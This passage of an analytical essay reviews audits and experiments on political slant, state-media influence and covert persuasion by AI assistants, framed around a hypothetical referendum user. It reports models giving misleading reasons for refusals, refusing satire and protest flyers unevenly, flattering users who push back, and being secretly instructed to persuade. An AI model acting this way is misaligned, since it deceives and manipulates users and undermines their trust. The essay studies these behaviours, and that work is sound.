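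A different test gives nearly the opposite result. In *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) had models vote on United Nations resolutions and compared their votes with those of real states. Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini were closest to Russia on twenty-first-century resolutions. DeepSeek was closest to France, and all four models were furthest from the United States.

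Chupilkin's explanation is that states often act against the principles that fill the texts models learn from. GPT-5's result also has a simpler explanation. It supported 97.3% of the resolutions, and a model that supports almost everything will look close to whichever states vote yes most often. DeepSeek supported only 37.8%. Ana can't learn much from either figure about how these models would summarise a trade treaty, where the usual problem is deciding what to leave out.

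On domestic politics, Ko cites an audit that compared models' votes with real votes in the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments. The models leaned left or towards the centre and were unfavourable to right-wing conservative parties. Ko also cites a study in which most of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East leaned left or centre-left. Because models from all these places share the lean, it probably doesn't come from one government's orders.

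### State media in models the state doesn't own

In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, May 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues ask whether a government can affect assistants that it neither owns nor regulates. They suspected that it could do so through the assistants' training text, and tested this in six studies.

The researchers first compared the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers use for training, with 530,694 newspaper articles that followed a government script and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. More than 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, shared long passages with this material. That is about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12%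 of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a firm couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites.

Because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, Waight and colleagues' second study gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from the official material and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web, so they had probably seen the official material in training.

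The third study tested whether such text changes answers. The researchers gave Llama 2, a model with little Chinese in its original training, extra training on Chinese documents. After only 6,400 scripted news articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, a version trained on 64,000 scripted news articles called it a democracy, while one trained on 64,000 ordinary Chinese web pages still called it an autocracy. This is the paper's strongest evidence of cause and effect, but nobody outside the firms knows how closely the experiment resembles the way they train their models.

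For the fourth study, the researchers asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants then read pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, unlabelled and translated into one language, and chose the one more favourable to China's government. They picked the answer to the Chinese question 75.3% of the time, but only about half the time when the question had nothing to do with China. With AI models as judges, the figure was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. These percentages show how often the answer to the Chinese question was judged more favourable, but not how much more favourable it was.

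The fifth study repeated the test with questions that people had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and got the same result. The sixth study extended the comparison beyond China to 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. In countries with little press freedom, the models' answers were more favorable to the government in the local language than in English. In countries with a free press, answers in the two languages were similar, or slightly more critical in the local language.

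Two findings count against the objection that people who write in Chinese may simply think better of China, without state influence. One is the results for free countries, where writers might also be expected to favour their own country. The other comes from the third study, in which scripted news moved the model further than other Chinese news about the same topics and dates. The comparison across countries is still only a correlation, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Less free countries may differ in other ways that matter, such as how much text exists in their languages.

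The paper's models are now old, so the team has repeated some of the studies and posted the results on its website. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All nine were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again finds that models describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. This time the team left out questions that a model refused in either language. The refusal rate in the cross-national test was 2.5% for GPT-5.5 and 33.6% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, so the result leaves out many more questions for some models than for others.

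DeepSeek V4 Pro also shows how a comparison between languages can mislead. Its Chinese answers about China were more favourable than its English ones only 59% of the time, but its English answers already strongly favoured China's government. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares models with each other within each language and places all the results on one scale. On that scale, V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, with about 40 times the average model's odds of giving the more favourable answer.

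State media can also reach an assistant through live web searches. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, report a test by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false claims in the news. Unlike most auditors, NewsGuard used the chatbots' public interfaces. It asked 11 chatbots about ten false claims that favoured China. When asked the kind of questions ordinary users ask, the chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English.

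Mistral's assistant said in English that there was no credible evidence that millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. In Mandarin, it said they had and cited the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Mistral told NewsGuard that it filters disinformation from its training text and blocks untrustworthy sites.

DeepSeek did worst overall, repeating the false claims 40% of the time, but Mistral and You.com were close behind at 38%. Each chatbot answered only 40 of these questions, so DeepSeek repeated a false claim in just one more answer than Mistral did. DeepSeek repeated more false claims in Mandarin than in English, another reason to doubt Ko's theory about foreign audiences. Lin and Blachez tested only claims that favour China, so their results can't show whether chatbots repeat American or Russian falsehoods as readily.

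### Refusing to criticise other people's governments

The Oversight Board, which rules on disputes over what people may post on Facebook and Instagram, tested ten models for *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). In March 2026 it asked them, in English and from Australia, for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of these places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or don't enforce them.

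On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive governments and 14% of those about the permissive ones, but the rates differed widely between models.

| Model | Maker | Refused, restrictive governments | Refused, permissive governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic (US) | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek (China) | 35% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google (US) | 30% | 1% |
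| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta (US) | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI (US) | 24% | 23% |
| Grok 4 Fast | xAI (US) | 0% | 0% |

A user can infer almost nothing about the size of this gap from the developer's nationality. DeepSeek's model has about the same gap as Google's and Meta's, and a smaller one than Anthropic's.

Users can see when a model refuses a request, but the models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. When Claude Sonnet 4 declined to write a flyer against Turkey's president, it said that it couldn't do so for any political figure in any country. It then wrote all five flyers that the Oversight Board requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Someone who had asked only about Turkey would have wrongly believed that the model treated all political figures the same way.

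The refusals don't show that the models favor authoritarian governments. In yes-or-no questions about whether to support a government, the models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, but 57% of those answers included reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 12% for permissive countries. A refusal to write a protest flyer for use in Thailand could therefore reflect concern that the protester will be imprisoned or deference to the king.

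Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of the requests for critical material about it, compared with 47.5% for the other permissive places. Taiwan's laws can't explain this, because people there criticise their leaders freely. The Oversight Board mentions training text, later training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes of these differences, but doesn't claim to know the cause of any of them. Its figures for individual models need some caution, because it says in one place that Gemini 3 Flash refused none of these requests and in another that the model refused 25% of those about Taiwan.

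The Board's results also complicate the finding that Amazon's copy of DeepSeek-R1 didn't deviate on China. The Board used copies that ran on Google's servers, with Google's optional filters switched off. DeepSeek-V3 still favoured China's authorities in all 60 of its yes-or-no answers about them, and R1 did so in 84% of its answers. The two audits used different questions and possibly different versions of R1. Moving a model to another company's servers may remove some of the slant, but it can't be counted on to remove all of it.

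### Intent, effects and long conversations

Audits can reveal a slant without showing whether anyone intended it. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, notes that neither the *Nature* paper nor the Oversight Board's test shows that Beijing deliberately manipulated American models. If the same model deviates on one company's servers but not on another's, the cause probably lies in how the first company trained or runs its copy. It would still take documents or witnesses to show who decided on this and why.

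An audit also examines only an assistant's answers, so it can't show how many people received them or how they affected users. A user may skim past a slanted sentence, disagree with it or already hold the view it favours, and only experiments with people can measure how often it changes someone's mind.

In most of these tests, auditors ask single questions with no history, whereas Ana had a long conversation about the treaty. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), an audit of American and Chinese models, adds that firms may apply instructions and filters that testers can't see. Auditors often test models through the interfaces that firms provide for software developers, so the app on Ana's phone may behave differently from the model they tested.

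Audits can easily miss rare slants too. Suppose an assistant slants its answer to a question one time in ten. Auditors who ask five times, as the Oversight Board did, will see no slanted answer 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If Ana's compatriots ask the same question 10,000 times, they will receive about 1,000 slanted answers.

Auditors have their own interests, and Ana can judge them much as she would judge experts. Ko, who represents Taiwanese voters, tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds through a trust it doesn't control, tested a Meta model. Anthropic reports that Claude scored 94% on a test of political even-handedness that Anthropic designed. These interests don't make the results wrong, but Anthropic's score gives Ana the least independent reason for trust because Anthropic controls Claude.

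She can also run a small audit herself. She could ask about the treaty in both her own language and English, or swap the two countries' names, and see whether the assistant's view of the arbitration panel changes. An hour of this would catch a crude slant, though it might miss a subtle one. She would also learn something about how the assistant handles this treaty, which she can't learn from any published audit of Chinese politics.

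### Ownership and influence come apart

An assistant's outlook often comes from sources outside its owner's country. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models to two questionnaires about morals and values with those of thousands of people. Every model answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese or telling the model to play a Chinese person made little difference. So a user in Beijing may have an assistant whose owner answers to the Chinese government but whose values are closer to those of Americans. A Mandarin speaker in Paris who asks a French assistant about Taiwan may get the account given by Xinhua, China's state news agency.

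Ownership predicts slant on some subjects where the controller has an obvious stake. DeepSeek's models favoured China's government in repeated audits, and Meta's chatbot stood out on questions about Meta. The maker's nationality is a much poorer guide to slant on general questions about history or economics.

The two kinds of slant also differ in how well publicity can correct them. OpenAI gains nothing when its model repeats Chinese state media, so an audit that exposes the fault gives the company a reason to fix it. GPT-4o scored 8 out of 10 on Ko's Chinese questions and GPT-5.2 scored 10, which suggests that exposure can work. The improvement is not always quick, as the newer models in *Model Audit* still favoured Beijing more in Chinese than in English.

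DeepSeek is in a different position because Chinese rules require its answers to conform to state ideology. Publishing an audit won't persuade the company to break the law, but users who read the audit can take their questions about China elsewhere.

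## Controlled experiments on whether slanted assistants change beliefs

Researchers use randomised experiments to test whether slanted assistants change people's beliefs. They ask people for their opinions, randomly assign them to talk to a slanted or a neutral assistant, and then ask again. Because assignment is random, a later difference between the groups that is too large to be chance can be attributed to the slant.

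The results are relevant to whether Ana could notice that somebody had interfered with her assistant, whether she could undo the effect on her reasoning, and how much power the assistant's controller has over her beliefs.

### One persuasive conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled human persuaders. Each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with a persuader for around 14 minutes, and rated it again. Nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a model. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

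| Persuader | Points moved, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Champion debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and earned bonuses based on how they compared with the AI. Their coaching was eight hours with a tool that let them question the model that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their conversations. The models lost their lead only when the researchers limited them to about 50 words a message and made them wait 90 seconds before sending each one.

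In another experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years competed against Claude Opus 4.6. Each tried to persuade people to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect. They also detected no effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

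Hause Lin and colleagues tested opinions of candidates instead of policies. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*, a conversation of about six minutes moved American voters' support by nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Brewminate reports shifts of about ten points in Canada and Poland. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

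Organisations other than the firm behind Ana's assistant could also do this. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) describes research with nearly 77,000 British participants, in which researchers trained very small, widely available models to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. A ministry or a campaign could therefore build its own persuasive chatbot, but it would have to get Ana to talk to it, whereas she already talks to the firm's assistant.

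### Eight weeks of covert slant

In those experiments, researchers paid people to discuss politics with a model instructed to persuade them, but ordinary users mostly talk about other things. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) therefore built their own assistant, with web search, voice input and other features of the commercial ones. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to it.

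They then randomly divided 3,160 of these people into groups. For eight weeks, 1,422 used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The assistant could raise UBI at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. The others used the same assistant without the instruction, and 632 of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about UBI at the end.

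The covert instruction moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. A shift of 0.36 would move someone in the middle past about 14% of other people, and a shift of 0.034 would move them past about 1%. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. On that measure, the covert instruction shifted support by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

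One reason for the gap is that the covert arguments often didn't reach users. After five weeks, only a third of users had seen one, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even then, 40% never saw UBI mentioned. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words naming UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the assistant more chances to persuade them had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but their views changed no more than other users' did.

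Users whose assistant had the secret instruction rated it slightly more biased than the control group rated theirs, by 0.12 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it, but trusted it just as much. Most of them probably noticed nothing specific, even though the consent form had mentioned that they might see persuasive material.

Ana asks about the treaty herself, whereas these users' assistant had to find an excuse to mention UBI. A smaller test by the same team is closer to her case. During the four-week warm-up, the team paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a randomly assigned hidden instruction either to present social media favourably or to give a balanced account.

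The favourable version moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the covert UBI arguments. Three weeks later the shift was still 0.10. A controller may therefore shift opinion much more by slanting answers to questions that people already ask than by covertly adding political arguments to conversations about something else.

### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Some assistants also finish people's sentences. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Maurice Jakesch, one of its co-authors, had people write about social media's effect on society while a language model suggested text that favoured one side. The slant appeared in what people wrote and in the opinions they gave afterwards, often without their noticing.

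Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, extended this to 2,582 people in two experiments, on topics including the death penalty and standardised testing. The shift was about half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. It occurred even in people who accepted none of the suggested text, and most were unaware of the slant.

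To study how opinionated assistants influence writers, Bhat and colleagues had 19 people write with one and interviewed each of them over a replay of the session. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers usually start by searching their memory for something to say. Here a suggestion appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before they had finished thinking, and they began judging the assistant's ideas instead of looking for their own. Topics raised in the suggestions tended to appear in the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that people had simply accepted.

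The writers nevertheless felt fully in control because they could edit everything. They could indeed change any sentence, but this did not protect them from missing an idea the assistant left out. If Ana asked her assistant to help with a letter to the local paper about the treaty, she could delete any sentence it offered and might still never think of the arbitration panel.

### Whether warnings help

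In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning roughly halved how far a conversation with an AI model moved people's political opinions. They told some participants that developers can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. All 3,208 participants then talked to a model that argued against their view on housing or another political question. Without the warning, opinions moved about 8 points out of 100 in the direction the model argued. Also telling participants which way the model would argue made no detectable difference, and the warning didn't significantly reduce their general trust in AI.

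*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether warning people that ChatGPT is politically biased makes it less persuasive. ChatGPT argued for the position of most academic economists with 2,144 Americans who held views those economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The strongest warning suggested that the model's training data favoured the party the person opposed, and showed OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. It reduced persuasion by 28% and led people to argue back more. Of those who saw this warning, 22% reversed their view, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning.

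The researchers had told ChatGPT to be truthful and argue for the experts' view, so this warning mostly kept people from adopting correct beliefs. Users who learn to distrust their assistant in general may resist its good arguments as well as its bad ones.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some users of writing assistants before they wrote and others afterwards, but opinions still shifted. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". A likely explanation is that people who are warned about an argument can argue back, while someone halfway through her own sentence has no opponent to argue with. The wording of the warnings also differed between the studies, so the format may not explain the whole contrast.

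### An "American" and a "Chinese" assistant

At least one experiment has varied the assistant's apparent nationality. In April 2026, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, introduced a chatbot to 403 American adults either as DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, or as ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese one. Both names were invented, and all participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbot argued against each participant's view for three rounds, either on government surveillance or on whether social media makes people stupid.

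Opinions moved about 10 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's side, and labelling the chatbot "Chinese" made no detectable difference. Participants conceded points and raised counter-arguments about as often with one chatbot as with the other. Before the conversation, they trusted the "Chinese" one less to be honest and well-meaning, but thought it just as competent. Liu and colleagues kept only participants who could recall the chatbot's name and country afterwards, so forgetting the label can't explain why it made no detectable difference.

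The study was small, so it can rule out only differences between the labels larger than about 5 points, which is nearly half the average shift. A Chinese start-up also had no obvious motive to mislead Americans on the topics tested, so ignoring the label may have been sensible. Americans might be more careful when asking ZhengheAI about Taiwan.

No published experiment seems to have tested Ana's full situation, in which users know that a foreign controller has a stake in the question they are asking. DiGiuseppe and Robison came closest with a warning that included a photograph of Altman, but he was the participants' compatriot. Their milder warning, which left him out, worked almost as well, with a cut of 23%.

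### Good reasons or bypassed judgment

A change of opinion is not by itself a loss of autonomy, since Ana may have changed her mind for a good reason. On Carter's account, a belief undermines her autonomy when it bypasses her competences and she can't easily shed it. Most of the experiments record only how far opinions moved, so their results don't show whether sound arguments or tricks moved them.

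The writing experiments come closest to separating the effect of arguments from other kinds of influence. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, biased suggestions shifted people's attitudes more than giving them ready-written arguments did. If the arguments alone had caused the shift, reading them should have had as large an effect. The extra effect could come from reasons if writing made people think harder about the arguments, but the interviews with writers are evidence against this, because the suggestions interrupted their thinking.

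Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated system to find and check the factual claims in each conversation. The AI models made about 37 claims per conversation, or about 12 when the researchers slowed them down. Persuaders who made more claims changed people's views more, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied (correlation of 0.05).

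The participants read the claims and weighed them, so this isn't bypassing in the strict sense. But they had nothing to check the claims against, like Truetemp in the room without books. In ordinary life they could have looked things up, though few people would check 37 claims.

Velez and colleagues' open conversations raise a different problem. They moved supporters of UBI against it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22, and the direction each person moved depended on an instruction somebody else had written. This is a problem even though UBI has respectable arguments on both sides and it is often reasonable to soften a view after hearing more of the other side. Ana would have the same problem with a list that omitted the strongest objection to the treaty.

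The experiments with warnings can't show whether people are responding to reasons or having their reasoning bypassed. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, a message about party politics made participants resist arguments that most economists accept. As Carter noted, people can reject a good belief because they dislike its source.

Another approach is to compare assistants with a process that most people think fair. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefings, questions competing experts and discusses the issue in small groups, and pollsters record their views before and after. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each discuss one of 12 topics with one of six models. The topics covered 65 policy proposals in all. The researchers asked the models only to be discussion partners, not to persuade, and compared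 the changes in opinion with those in four earlier deliberative polls on the same proposals.

On average, the models moved people in the same direction as the polls had, and a control group that talked about travel showed no such pattern. The Chinese model, DeepSeek, had much the same effect as the five American ones. More than half of the proposals were about how chatbots should behave, a subject in which all six firms have an interest, and the pattern held for those proposals too.

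This is the most reassuring result for assistants that nobody has told to persuade. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Two processes can move opinions in the same direction by different means, and the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together while the conversations did not. The topics also included no issue like Taiwan, on which audits have found DeepSeek's answers slanted.

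### What a small shift does to a referendum

Suppose that 40% of voters use Ana's assistant and a covert slant raises support for Yes among them by 1 point, as in the UBI experiment. Total support for Yes rises by 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points and No loses the same amount, so the margin moves by 0.8 points. That would turn a 50.3–49.7 win for No into a 50.1–49.9 win for Yes, but it would not reverse a 51–49 win for No.

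Some votes are that close. In 2014 Swiss voters approved limits on immigration with 50.3% in favour, and a shift of this size the other way would have defeated the proposal. It would not have changed the result of Quebec's 1995 sovereignty referendum, which No won with 50.6%.

Velez and colleagues' 1-point estimate has a 95% confidence interval of −1.6 to 3.7 points. At the upper end, total support would move by about 1.5 points and the margin by 3, enough to reverse a 51–49 result. At the lower end, the slant would move support in the opposite direction.

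Several features of the experiment suggest that a real effort might achieve less:

- The researchers chose UBI because they expected few people to have firm views on it, whereas a national treaty vote would have parties, newspapers and relatives arguing for months.
- They paid participants for holding at least ten conversations a week, and they steered everyone towards economic topics.
- Their assistant always argued against the user's own view. A controller who wants a Yes vote gains nothing by converting people who already support it, and may not be able to make them keener. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which conversations made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but attempts to strengthen those views failed.

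However, voters ask about a referendum on their own initiative. If a quarter of the assistant's users, or 10% of the electorate, ask it about the treaty and a slanted answer moves support among them by 5 points, total support would move by 0.5 points and the margin by 1 point. Nobody has measured the 5-point effect in votes, but it is five times the covert effect, the same ratio as in the social media test.

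Velez and colleagues planned to measure opinions again four weeks after the experiment, but dropped the plan because the initial effect was so small. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the shift had gone within ten months. If Ana read a slanted answer in spring, its effect might fade before an autumn vote, but an answer she read in the last week would have only days to wear off.

Almost all of this evidence comes from paid volunteers in the United States and Britain, and nearly all the experiments tested an assistant that argued for something. None tested an assistant that accurately summarized a long document but left out one clause.

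## Surveys and usage records of how people rely on assistants

How much a slanted assistant could sway a referendum depends on how many voters use it and how many ask it about the vote. The earlier examples assumed 40% of the electorate for the first and 10% for the second. Surveys and usage records suggest that these guesses are about right for several rich countries. They also show whether people have a way to notice a slant, still see sources they could compare with an answer, and could leave a controller they can't hold to account.

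### How many people ask

The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys news audiences in dozens of countries for its annual Digital News Report. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, a chapter of the 2026 edition, found that 10% of people had used a chatbot for news in the past week, up from 7% a year earlier. Only 1% called chatbots their main source of news. According to Press Gazette (2026), weekly use had risen to 12% in Greece and 14% in South Korea but was flat in Britain and the United States.

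A separate survey, the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), covers only nine countries but asks about more than news. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026), one of the survey's researchers, reports that 51% of people in the six countries with earlier data use a conversational AI system every week. In the past week, 38% had used one to get information, up from 11% in 2024. That includes 24% who had researched a topic, while 20% had asked for advice and only 9% had used AI for news.

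Politics isn't one of these categories. If Ana asks her assistant what the treaty says about appeals, she may not think of that as news, so the 9% probably misses many political questions. The 24% who research a topic must include many people with non-political questions, such as which washing machine to buy. The share of political users probably lies between 9% and 24%, and it would rise before a referendum.

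Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates use from data that the company's products send back, not from a survey, and adjusts for each country's population, devices and internet access. It estimates that 70.1% of people aged 15 to 64 in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 63.4% in Singapore and 47.8% in France. The adjustments could be wrong where few people use Microsoft's products, but the European figures are close to the Reuters Institute's survey results.

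Many people also see AI answers without choosing to consult an assistant. Simon reports that 57% had seen an AI-generated answer in a search engine in the past week.

### Whose assistants they use

Most of this reliance is on foreign firms. The research firm Graphite counted 76 billion visits to six chatbots in September 2026, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT received more than 81% of them. DoNews' *ChatGPT全球流量占比超81%，主导地位强势反弹* (2026), an automatically generated news brief on the same study, reports that 91.2% of AI traffic comes from outside the United States. If both figures describe the same traffic, at most 8.8% of visits come from the United States. Even if all of those went to ChatGPT, ChatGPT visits from other countries would still make up about 72% of the total.

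Another firm, Sensor Tower, seems to contradict this. 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) reports its figures for the end of May 2026:

| Assistant | Controller | Monthly users | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI (US) | Over 1.1 billion | 46.4% |
| Gemini | Google (US) | 662 million | 27.7% |
| Claude | Anthropic (US) | 245 million | 10.3% |
| Each other assistant, including DeepSeek | Various | Not given | Under 5% |

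One of the two firms counts users and the other counts visits. All three shares imply a total of about 2.4 billion, the sum of every service's users, so a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice. Someone who opens ChatGPT twenty times a month and Gemini once adds one user to each service, but twenty visits to ChatGPT and one to Gemini. American firms have more than four-fifths of the market on either measure.

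Chinese assistants matter more in particular countries than these totals suggest. Euronews (2026) reports Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia, and did well in Ethiopia, Zimbabwe and Uganda. Its share was 89% in China but low in North America and Europe, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). Few people in Belarus or Cuba use AI, so the large shares there may represent few users. Microsoft sells a rival assistant and forbids its staff to use DeepSeek, though it had little reason to exaggerate a competitor's success.

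A user in Minsk probably depends on a Chinese company, and a user in Lisbon or Nairobi on an American one, though the user in Lisbon has more recourse.

### Trust, and what people know about the controller

Across the nine countries in Simon's survey, 75% of people who had used AI to answer factual questions trusted the answers, as did 72% of those who had used it for news. Trust was lower in the Digital News Report, where 20% of all respondents trusted news from chatbots, including 44% of chatbot users and 17% of everyone else. Using chatbots may build trust, but people who already trust them are also more likely to start using them.

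High trust is compatible with autonomy if users can give a reason for it. But only 21% of people in Simon's survey said they used AI because its information was more reliable than other sources, while 64% mentioned getting answers faster and more easily. Speed is a good reason to use an assistant, but it doesn't show that the answers are right.

The Reuters Institute's trust figures cover chatbots in general or particular brands, so it is hard to compare trust in American, Chinese and domestic assistants. Its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that trust was highest for a few major brands, led by ChatGPT. This could reflect opinions about America, good experiences with the product, or familiarity with the name. The best evidence on national origin is still the small experiment with the invented "American" and "Chinese" chatbots.

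Some users do react to what they learn about the company that controls an assistant. InternetUA's *Частка ChatGPT на ринку ШІ вперше опустилася нижче 50%* (2026) attributes part of ChatGPT's falling market share to users who lost trust in the service over OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the American defence department. This is an analyst's explanation of a market trend, and Gemini's integration into Google's other products probably mattered too.

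Questions about brands don't show whether people know who controls their assistant. An app may run on another firm's model, so a user can name the app's brand and still be wrong about who decides what it says. ClickOrlando reports that DeepSeek does well in many places where it is the default chatbot on phones made by Chinese companies such as Huawei. Someone who uses the assistant that came with her phone may never have asked who made it.

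### How often people check

The Digital News Report asked people in 27 countries how often they click through to the original news source. Four per cent said they always or often do so from AI chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines and 17% from social media. These percentages include people who don't use the service for news. Only 9% use chatbots for news, so the 4% is a little under half of those users. Chatbot users were also more likely than search or social media users to say they click to verify the news or find out about its source.

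However, the Reuters Institute warns that people tend to overstate their good habits. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) cites a survey in which only one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The browser-extension experiment on Google's AI summaries recorded what people did, and they rarely opened a summary's links. Many of those searches probably needed no checking, but Ana shouldn't assume that half of her compatriots open the treaty after reading a summary of it.

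People may also check one assistant against another. According to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), a summary of the Reuters Institute's survey, weekly users have about two AI systems on average. Many of them could still have only one, and others may use one system for work and another at home without ever putting the same question to both.

About a third of people who get news from chatbots ask them whether a news source is reliable, according to the Reuters Institute. This use ranks high in Hong Kong, Turkey, Hungary and Romania, where the press is less free or people trust the news less. Asking a chatbot may be sensible for someone whose newspapers all repeat the government's line, but it also means relying on the assistant to assess the sources that could expose its own slant. The figures don't show whether these users have any other way to check.

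Firms' own records show what users do inside a conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, each with a different user. About 6% of these users asked what they should do in their own lives, most often about health, careers, relationships or money. Users disagreed with Claude in 21% of the conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas.

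Arguing with an assistant is a poor way to test it. When users pushed back, Claude gave excessively agreeable answers in 18% of conversations, compared with 9% when they didn't. If Ana objects to the assistant's answer about the arbitration panel and it then agrees with her, she has learned little about whether her objection was sound.

Anthropic also found that 22% of people mentioned seeking support elsewhere, for example from family or professionals. Others may have done so without telling Claude. Anthropic says that transcripts can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom they would otherwise have asked.

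### When users hand over their judgment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Their paper, *Who's in Charge?*, looks for conversations in which people hand their judgment to an assistant. It calls a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her own values, or her actions don't fit those values.

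One example is a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince him that the land is only scrub, or pressure him into putting economic needs first when he cares more about the forest. Or he might ask it to write his comment to the planners and send one that doesn't express his view.

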